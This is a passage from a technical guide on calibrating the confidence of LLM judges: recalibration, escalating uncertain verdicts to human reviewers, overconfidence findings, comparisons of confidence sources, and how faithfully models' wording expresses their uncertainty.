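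A recalibration rule fitted on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had eight small open models state the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including maths, code and summaries. They fitted each rule on one task and applied it to another, which gave 448 combinations. Without recalibration, the average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge gets by always saying 50%.

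| Method and source of labels | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Calibrating with 16 labels from the right task helped more than reusing a calibration rule fitted on another task. With so few labels, temperature scaling probably does best because it has only one number to fit. A borrowed rule can also do more harm to a better judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.232 before calibration. Platt scaling fitted on another task made the score worse by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. This result comes from one judge and 40 items per task.

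The tester can't avoid this labelling by checking that the judge is about as accurate on both tasks. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example. On each of two tasks, a judge gives half the answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%, and half of all the answers are correct. On the first task, the two numbers match the true rates. On the second, they are reversed, so 75% of the answers given 25% are correct. The scores and the overall accuracy are identical, but the ECE is 0 on the first task and 0.5 on the second.

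A tester who recalibrates the scores also has to adjust any cut-off applied to them. In the same study, the tester accepted judgements that scored at least 0.5. Platt scaling lowered many scores below 0.5, so the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose even though the probabilities were better.

Better discrimination requires a change in the judge or in what it knows. Training can help, but it doesn't always. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise because the model kept giving the same few high confidence scores and rarely tried lower ones. Both measures improved when they first trained the model on examples with confidence scores spread across the whole scale.

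### Escalation

Testers often accept a judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to people for review. In the example, the tester might send the 40 verdicts with 60% confidence. The judge is right on 125 of the remaining 160, or 78%, compared with 75.5% on all 200, so accuracy improves only slightly.

The people reviewing 40 verdicts would see 14 of the 49 wrong ones, whereas 40 chosen at random would include about 10. If the reviewers always decide correctly, overall accuracy becomes 82.5%, compared with about 80.4% for random checking. If the confidence scores perfectly separated wrong verdicts from right ones, all 40 reviewed verdicts would be wrong, and the judge would be right on 94% of the rest.

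Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the cut-off so that the accepted verdicts meet a chosen standard. The tester picks a target, such as 85% agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a very high cut-off and count the wrong verdicts among the labelled items above it.
2. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. With a 10% risk, this is the rate at which so few errors, or fewer, would occur only 10% of the time.
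3. If the limit is within the target, lower the cut-off and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last cut-off that passed.

Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order keeps the overall risk at 10%. A tester who tried them all and picked the most convenient one would be more likely to pick one that passed by luck. The table shows the method applied to the 200 verdicts.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit |
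| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 26% |
| 85% | 160 | 35 | 22% | 27% |
| 60% | 200 | 49 | 24.5% | 29% |

A target of 70% agreement allows an error rate of up to 30%, so every cut-off passes and the judge keeps all 200 verdicts. At a target of 75%, the first cut-off fails and the method accepts no verdicts. The guarantee protects the tester from a judge with poor discrimination but can't make that judge useful.

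Jung and colleagues therefore replaced stated confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo on one benchmark, with a measure of agreement between several simulated annotators. They also used a chain of judges. The cheap Mistral 7B judged each comparison first. If its confidence was too low, the comparison went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. The system gave no verdict if GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was too low as well. The table shows results on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85%, based on 1,000 random draws of 500 labelled items.

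| How the cut-off was chosen | Comparisons judged | Draws that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cut-off, GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Cut-off of 85%, as if confidence were calibrated | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest cut-off that met the target on the labelled items, GPT-4 Turbo only | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Tests in a fixed order, chain of three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Treating the stated confidence as a probability almost never met the target. Choosing the cut-off that just met the target on the labelled items worked about half the time, because chance raises the judge's score on those items about as often as it lowers it. The full method met the target about as often as promised and used GPT-4 Turbo for only 17.5% of its verdicts.

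The guarantee assumes that the labelled items come from the same source as the new ones. When Jung and colleagues took the labelled items from one set of judged models and the new items from another, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But the guarantee applies only to the average over all accepted verdicts. In the running example, the judge is right on 80% of model A's answers and 86% of model B's, so a target of 82% could be met overall but missed for A.

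Escalation can also distort the reported score. In the Chatbot Arena test, people agreed with each other less on the comparisons the judges skipped (82%) than on those the judges decided (90%). A ranking based only on the accepted verdicts therefore covers the clearer cases. The tester should add human verdicts for the skipped comparisons or state that the score leaves them out.

Newer methods build on this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted pairwise verdicts and combines the judge's preferences from both orders of the answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and flags the item for human review only if it is still uncertain. Unlike changing the cut-off, searching can give the judge information it lacked.

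### Patterns of overconfidence

Most studies find that language models are overconfident, and those used as judges are too. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, for verdicts and confidence on JudgeBench. The table shows four of the judges, with ECE in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
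| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 89.4 |

If a judge is overconfident at every level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average stated confidence. The sums suggest that these judges were about 89% confident on average, whether they were right 42% or 77% of the time. For nine of the 14, the sum was between 88% and 93%. Nearly all the judges stated about the same confidence, so the more accurate ones looked better calibrated largely because their accuracy was closer to it.

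The same insensitivity produces overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model guesses the age at death, then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from US life tables. With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 points when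 the true chance rose by 82.

Noise can explain this without any special flaw in self-assessment. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, whose confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, against 0.48 for the others. Because of this pattern, a correction fitted on easy items will leave the judge overconfident on hard ones, where it makes most of its mistakes.

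Newer models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures and gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each. Eight had already been solved. If its estimates were right, it would be expected to solve at least 46 of the other 92, but it produced answers to 11 in just under three weeks. It might have answered more with more time. The model also chose the problems based on its own estimates, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

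Stated confidence also tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of 90% or more on 91% of the items in one test. Almost no answers therefore fell below a cut-off of 50%, but a cut-off between 90% and 95% did divide the answers of most models. In a set of tests where the choice of prompt mattered as much as the choice of model, AUROC averaged 0.607, so the 0.58 in the example is not unusual.

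Some 2026 models cluster their confidence scores more tightly than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs and found that 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% to 100%, while Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out.

Some models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence was clearly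 informative. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Because models differ this much, subtracting the same amount from every judge's confidence would make some judges' confidence less accurate.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

A model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents that answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers in two ways, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models rated how likely each answer was to be correct. Since the answers were the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from the framing.

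When the models gave percentages on MMLU, their confidence was on average 18 points higher for answers that were supposedly their own. When they chose phrases such as "somewhat high", the gap was about 26 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure. The gap for percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

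This differs from self-preference because it can occur even when the judge did not write the answer it is grading. The verdict is also the judge's own output, so its confidence in that verdict may be inflated.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose asking for the confidence in a message that presents the answer as the user's. In the percentage format, this lowered the average ECE on MMLU by 0.18. A tester could do the same with verdicts by starting a new conversation, showing the item and the verdict, and asking how likely the verdict is to be right. The study covered answers rather than verdicts, so the tester should try both framings on the labelled sample. If the judge is already underconfident, lowering its stated confidence would make its calibration worse.

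### A test that needs no labels

If two opponents debate and one must win, their true chances of winning sum to 100%. When the chances they state regularly sum to more, they are overconfident, and nobody has to decide who won. Over many debates, the two sides' win rates must average 50%, so:

average overconfidence = (average sum of the two stated chances − 100%) / 2

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models and, after every speech, privately asked each side for its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, so the models' overconfidence grew from 23 points to 33 after they had read their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave a final estimate of 75% or higher.

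The averages are stronger evidence of overconfidence than any single debate. In a single debate, both opponents could reasonably give estimates above 50%, because neither had yet seen the other's latest speech. That can't explain the averages, since reasonable estimates based on partial information should still match the win rate over many debates. When the models debated copies of themselves and the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

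The same arithmetic works for any set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. In the MMLU experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in each of the four options separately. The four numbers should have summed to 100%. Depending on the format, the average sum was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

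If a judge's stated confidences are probabilities, the chance it gives that an answer is correct and the chance it gives that the answer is wrong should sum to 100%. A tester can check this by asking for each in a separate call. If the replies are 85% and 40%, they sum to 125%, so at least one is off by 12.5 points or more. For pairwise comparisons, the tester asks for the chance that each answer is better, and for the chance of a tie if the format allows one.

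A judge that fails this test is certainly miscalibrated, but passing proves little. A judge would pass if it gave every answer 50%, or if it always gave the wrong answer 90% and the right one 10%.

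## Choosing where the judge's confidence comes from

A stated percentage is the easiest confidence score to get from a judge, but a tester has four alternatives: the probability the model gave to the word that states its verdict, the agreement between repeated runs, features of the judge's written reasoning, and a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a tester has to check the calibration of the source they plan to use.

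### Five scores for one verdict

Suppose a judge writes out its reasoning and then fails an answer. The five sources might give these scores:

| Source | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | The judge writes "fail, 95%" | 0.95 |
| Token probability | P("fail") / [P("fail") + P("pass")] = 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Repeated runs | 7 of 10 runs return "fail" | 0.70 |
| Written reasoning | Regression on features of the text, such as the share of steps that agree with the verdict | 0.78 |
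| Activation classifier | Weighted sum of the model's internal activations | 0.74 |

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text and uses a few extra output tokens. Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but the provider has to return them. Repeated runs need only text, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Scoring the reasoning takes no extra calls if the judge already writes it out, though the tester needs several hundred labelled verdicts to fit the regression. The activation classifier also needs labels and access to the model's internal states, which in practice means an open-weight model.

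Token probabilities are often close to 1 when the judge reasons first. Reasoning that ends with "so the final price is wrong" makes the word "fail" almost certain, whether or not the reasoning is sound. With r standing for one possible line of reasoning:

P(fail | answer) = sum over all r of P(r | answer) × P(fail | answer, r)

The token probability measures how likely the verdict is given the one line of reasoning that the judge happened to write. If 70% of the possible lines lead to "fail" and 30% lead to "pass", the token probability in a single run will be near 1 whichever verdict the judge reaches. The share of repeated runs that end in "fail" estimates the 70%, though with ten runs the margin of error is about 28 points. Both numbers measure how consistent the judge is, not how accurate it is.

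### Why testers used to prefer token probabilities

The older advice was to use token probabilities whenever they were available. Part of the case for it came from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. They noticed that judges asked for a score from 1 to 5 tended to give the same digit, such as 3, which left many answers tied. Their method replaces that digit with an average:

score = sum of (each possible score × its token probability)

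*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses this method. Its GPT-4o judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and if the judge gives 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", the answer gets 34. This makes the grade finer but doesn't measure how likely it is to be right.

On the news summaries in SummEval, the weighting raised the rank correlation with expert scores from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues got their best result, 0.514, by running it 20 times and counting how often it gave each score.

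*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provided the evidence against stated confidence. The five models it tested, including GPT-4, mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, but were right much less often. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison.

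Xiong and colleagues also weighted each repeated run by its stated confidence. If three runs return "fail, 90%", "fail, 80%" and "pass, 60%", the score for "fail" is (90 + 80) / (90 + 80 + 60) = 74%, instead of the 67% that counting runs would give.

Other early studies disagreed about which source was better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, and a 2024 study which found that token probabilities were better on less common questions. It also shows that the better source can depend on how a study measures the difference, even when the answers are the same.

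### A prompt for better stated confidence

Hsiao (2026) argues in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the older advice no longer holds for recent commercial models. The study tests up to 18 models on three benchmarks: SummEval, HelpSteer2 (800 sampled chat responses with crowd ratings) and AggreFact (2,700 claims to check against source documents). The judge answers True or False to questions such as whether a source supports a claim, then states its confidence from 0 to 100 using a written description of each level.

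Hsiao adds two instructions to this basic prompt. One warns the judge that it has "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and should look for reasons it might be wrong. The other tells it to argue for True, then for False, before deciding. The judge does all of this in a single call.

On AggreFact, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% according to the paper's calibration plot, or from 9.1% to 3.3% according to its main results table. Both figures are expected calibration error (ECE), computed with equal numbers of verdicts in each bin. The error fell for all ten models in this test, five of which appear below. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

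| Judge | Calibration error, basic prompt | Full prompt | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | Full prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | 83.3% | 83.0% |

With the longer, full prompt, the five older models lost 1.8 points of balanced accuracy on average, which lowers Youden's J by 0.036, while the five newer ones gained 0.7 points. (Hsiao calls the newer group "post-2025", but the dividing line falls around the middle of 2025.) The newer models were not better calibrated, however, as their calibration error with this prompt averaged 7.9%, compared with 6.7% for the older ones.

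The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Used alone, it cut calibration error by 4.5 points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones, while arguing both sides without the warning changed the error by at most 0.2 points. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the two-sided argument to the warning raised the error by about 2 points. The argument did improve the newer models' accuracy by an average of 0.6 points. A tester who mainly wants better calibration can start with the warning alone, which adds only a few lines of input.

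The prompt improved the Brier score in 67 of 90 combinations of model and task, clearly so in 38, and did not clearly worsen it in any. But the warning could make an underconfident judge worse. Hsiao compared the prompt with a plain request for confidence and with G-Eval's scoring, but not with scores recalibrated on a labelled sample. Recalibration might achieve much of the same improvement.

Hsiao's direct comparison with token probabilities is much narrower. It covers four GPT models grading single summaries in SummEval, but not pairwise comparisons or tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. It measured how well each score tracked expert ratings, and how much that relationship weakened for qualities the experts disagreed about more. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the correlation with expert ratings rose steadily for stated confidence but fluctuated for token probabilities. In the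 GPT-5 models, the correlation for stated confidence also depended less on how much the experts agreed.

The token method asked for a rating from 1 to 5, while the stated-confidence method used a different prompt that asked for True or False with a confidence. The comparison also did not measure how well calibrated the token probabilities were. It is evidence that stated confidence has become a good way to rank summaries with recent GPT models, but not that it is better calibrated than token probabilities.

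Lack of access is often a more decisive reason to use stated confidence. Hsiao lists what the main vendors return:

- Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards.
- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return up to 20 alternatives for each token, GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, in some configurations only.

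Five alternative tokens are too few for G-Eval's method on a scale from 0 to 100 if the model spreads its probability over many scores. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.4 gives token probabilities only when the tester turns reasoning off.

### Pairwise comparisons

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested pairwise verdicts, which Hsiao left out. On 490 pairs of answers, the study compared the token probability of "A" with the probability the judge stated when asked how likely A was to be better. The table groups the pairs by each score and shows how often A was better according to the reference scores.

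| Range of the score | Stated probability: average | A was better | Token probability: average | A was better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap between the score and the outcome was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average gives every row equal weight, whereas an ordinary ECE weights each row by its number of pairs. For token probabilities, the ordinary ECE would probably be higher than 0.27, because most of them were in the top and bottom rows, where the gaps were 0.37 and 0.29. The stated probabilities also separated the pairs better. A was better in 12% of the pairs in the bottom row and 76% in the top row, compared with 31% and 61% for token probabilities.

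Landesberg attributes the difference to asking for only "A" or "B", which makes the model commit to an answer before its probabilities are read. The description of this test doesn't name the judge, so testers can't assume the result applies to their own judge.

A judge can also state its uncertainty as a range. When Landesberg asked a judge for a 95% interval around each score on a 0 to 100 scale, the intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time. Their width was still useful for deciding what to check. In a test of picking the best of four answers, the potential gain from human labels was 3.6 times as large for the fifth of prompts with the widest intervals as for the fifth with the narrowest.

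### Combining stated confidence with token probabilities

The clustering of stated confidence leaves the tester few cut-offs to choose from. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3 32B used only eight values on a set of film reviews, and that more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. They therefore apply G-Eval's idea to the digits of the confidence itself:

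confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Each digit's average is weighted by the token probabilities. Suppose the judge writes "95", but the probabilities for the tens digit are 70% for 9 and 30% for 8, and those for the units digit are 80% for 5 and 20% for 0. The averages are 8.7 and 4, so the confidence becomes 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit already generated.

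The table gives averages over four text-classification datasets. Costs are relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Two likeliest labels, with a confidence for each | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
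| Agreement between four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four runs | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

Weighting the digits barely changes the calibration error, and asking for two labels does better on both measures. The main benefit of weighting is a finer scale. With weighted digits, a tester could reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by setting aside 28.1% of the items. With plain stated confidence, the tester would have to set aside 39.7%, because no cut-off in between was available. The number of possible scores also affects how repeated runs compare with other methods. Four runs can produce only a few levels of agreement, and Merdjanovska and colleagues show that a common way of calculating average accuracy assumes cut-offs between those levels that don't exist. Correcting this moved agreement between runs from first place to last among five methods.

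These were classification tasks with short labels, not tests of judges. For a judge that already writes several hundred words of reasoning, adding a confidence score would raise the cost by far less than 70%. The ECE figures can also mislead, since random confidence scores had an ECE of 0.223, lower than that of all but one method in the table.

Token probabilities can still be better calibrated than stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on general-knowledge questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, both in the African languages and in English. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but Hsiao's result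 may not apply to a judge that works in less common languages.

### Features of the written reasoning

A judge that checks a text claim by claim leaves a record that may contradict its verdict. VERDI, a method from the job site Indeed, turns that record into a confidence score without any further calls to the model. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, check each against the source, and then give a verdict. A program calculates three main features:

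- the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict
- the share of claims on the majority side, so that an even split scores 0.5
- the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, weighted by length

It also counts words, hedges such as "however", negations and quotations. A logistic regression, fitted to labelled verdicts, combines these features into one probability.

The table gives AUROC on SummEval and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

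| Judge | Token probability, SummEval | VERDI, SummEval | Token probability, FEVER | VERDI, FEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 0.755 | – | 0.662 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, because the judge wrote its verdict at the end of a structured record. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. On scientific claims, VERDI reached an AUROC of 0.910 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.798 with GPT-5.4-mini. On FEVER, VERDI did clearly better than a method that samples five lines of reasoning (0.737 against 0.582), but the two were about equal on SummEval (0.667 against 0.652, on a smaller sample).

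The features could save human reviewers a lot of work. On three of Indeed's own tests with GPT-5.4-mini, sending 18% to 23% of the verdicts for review caught 71% to 88% of the errors, compared with about 20% for random selection. Qi and colleagues report these figures at the best cut-off, so results on new verdicts will probably be somewhat weaker.

VERDI can't detect reasoning that is consistent but wrong. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the steps agreed with the verdict. Its first feature, the share of steps that agree with the verdict, can also count against sound reasoning. If three of four claims are supported and the judge rightly fails the text because of the fourth, only one step in four agrees with the verdict.

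VERDI did worse than token probabilities when the judge only had to decide whether a text contained any claims about the applicant (0.806 against 0.912), and worse than stated confidence at spotting exaggerated promises (0.459 against 0.735). The regression may also fail on a new task, since weights fitted to Indeed's data had an AUROC of 0.517 on SummEval, close to chance. VERDI also doesn't apply to pairwise comparisons.

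### A classifier on the model's activations

An open-weight model gives the tester access to the activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, take the activations at the last token of the judge's output, usually from a middle layer, and train a linear model to predict whether the verdict is right:

confidence = weights × activations + constant

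Training picks the weights and constant that minimize the Brier score on labelled verdicts, and leaves the judge unchanged. Radharapu and colleagues used a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of answers for training and initial testing. They then tested the classifier on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench. The table shows ECE for three of the eight judges.

| Judge and benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement between ten runs | Activation classifier |
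| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, JudgeBench | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, RewardBench | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |

The classifier usually did best on JudgeBench, using about a tenth of the compute of ten runs. On RewardBench, its confidence was too low. The judges' stated confidence, high as usual, happened to be about correct on that benchmark because they were right so often. Radharapu and colleagues consider the classifier's caution useful where mistakes have serious consequences, but its scores would still need recalibration for an easy task.

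The comparison also favours the classifier because it learned from thousands of labels, while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. AUROC is a fairer measure because ordinary recalibration hardly changes it. Averaged over the seven judges with published figures on JudgeBench, AUROC was 0.62 for the classifier, 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.53 for a measure based on token probabilities. Much of the classifier's advantage in calibration may therefore come from its labels rather than from better information in the activations. For a tester who has those labels, recalibrating the stated confidence is simpler and worth trying first.

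### Choosing by access and budget

| What the tester has | Where to start | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text output and one call per item | Stated confidence, with and without the warning against overconfidence | Few distinct values, and lower accuracy in older models if they also argue both sides |
| Text output, a judge that checks claims against a source, and several hundred labels | Stated confidence plus features of the reasoning | Poor transfer to new tasks, and consistent but wrong reasoning |
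| Token probabilities | Stated confidence with weighted digits, compared with the verdict's token probability | Probabilities stuck near 1 after written reasoning |
| Text output and money for five to ten runs per item | Average stated confidence over the runs, compared with their agreement | Mistakes that the judge repeats every time |
| An open-weight judge and thousands of labels | Recalibrated stated confidence, then an activation classifier | Scores that are too low on easy tasks, and retraining whenever the judge changes |

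The tester can compare the sources on the same labelled verdicts, recalibrating each source's scores on one half and measuring Brier score and AUROC on the other. A small sample can only reveal large differences. With 200 test verdicts, about a quarter of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the test can't distinguish 0.60 from 0.62. If two sources score that close together, the tester should use the cheaper one.

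When money is short, the tester can also have the judge grade every answer once with a stated confidence, then rerun it only on those whose confidence is near the cut-off for human review. This misses mistakes the judge made with high confidence, so the tester should also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts.

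## Scoring how confident another text sounds

A judge can also score how sure another model's answer sounds. This score, called decisiveness, runs from 0 for wording that commits to nothing to 1 for a flat statement. Testers use it to find out whether a model warns its readers when it is unsure.

Suppose a user asks a model when a bridge opened, and the model replies, "It was probably 1987." Three different numbers describe this answer.

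| Quantity | How to measure it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisiveness: how sure the text sounds | Ratings from readers, or from a judge that imitates them | 0.69 |
| The judged model's own confidence | Share of repeated answers that also say 1987 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | Share of similar answers that are correct | 0.50 |

Wording is faithful when its decisiveness matches the model's own confidence, and calibrated when its decisiveness matches the model's accuracy. These aims can conflict. In this example, the model says "probably" but gives the same year 18 times out of 20, so it sounds less sure than it is. Only half of such answers are right, however, so a reader who takes "probably" at face value will still trust it too much. Replacing "probably" with "almost certainly", which people read as about 0.92, would make the answer more faithful but more misleading.

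The three numbers also differ in practice. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin et al., 2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. Its reasoning steps had an average decisiveness of 0.55. When the model rewrote those steps, the new versions were consistent with the originals 70% of the time. Only 11% of its final answers were right.

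### The usual procedure

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithfulness in four steps, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge:

1. The judge splits the answer into separate claims. "The bridge opened in 1987 and was probably the city's first" contains two.
2. The judge scores the decisiveness of each claim. Its prompt includes example sentences with scores drawn from human ratings. In the version that Gani and colleagues use, a sentence with "probably" has 0.689, one with "about even" has 0.506, and "The answer is 100" has 1.
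3. The judged model answers the question 20 more times. The judge decides whether each new answer supports the claim (1 point), contradicts it (0) or does neither (half a point). The average is the model's confidence in the claim.
4. The tester compares the two scores:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose 14 of the 20 new answers support the 1987 date, 4 contradict it and 2 don't mention it. The model's confidence in the date is (14 + 1) / 20 = 0.75, and its decisiveness is 1 because the original answer states the date without hedging. For the claim about the city's first bridge, 6 answers support it, 8 contradict it and 6 don't mention it, so the confidence is 0.45 and the decisiveness is 0.69. The gaps between confidence and decisiveness are 0.25 and 0.24, so the faithfulness is about 0.75.

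The half points can distort the result for long answers. If none of the 20 new answers mentions a detail, the model's confidence in it comes out as 0.5, even if the model would confirm the detail every time when asked directly.

### Averaging over many answers

A plain average of faithfulness favours models whose confidence is usually high. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers without hedging, and its confidence is 0.95 on 900 of them and 0.25 on the other 100. Its average faithfulness is 0.88, although it expresses no doubt in the 100 low-confidence answers.

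Liu and colleagues therefore sort the answers by the model's confidence into ten bins of equal width, from 0 to 1. They average the faithfulness within each bin, then average the ten results to get a score called cMFG. Each bin counts equally, however many answers it contains. If all ten bins contain answers, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

A model can score well on this measure without adjusting its wording. If every answer sounded 50% sure, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score would be 0.75. None of the 16 models in *MetaFaith* averaged more than 0.62 when given simple instructions to express uncertainty. The tester should also check whether decisiveness rises with confidence. It hardly did in those tests, where the rank correlation between the two across datasets was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

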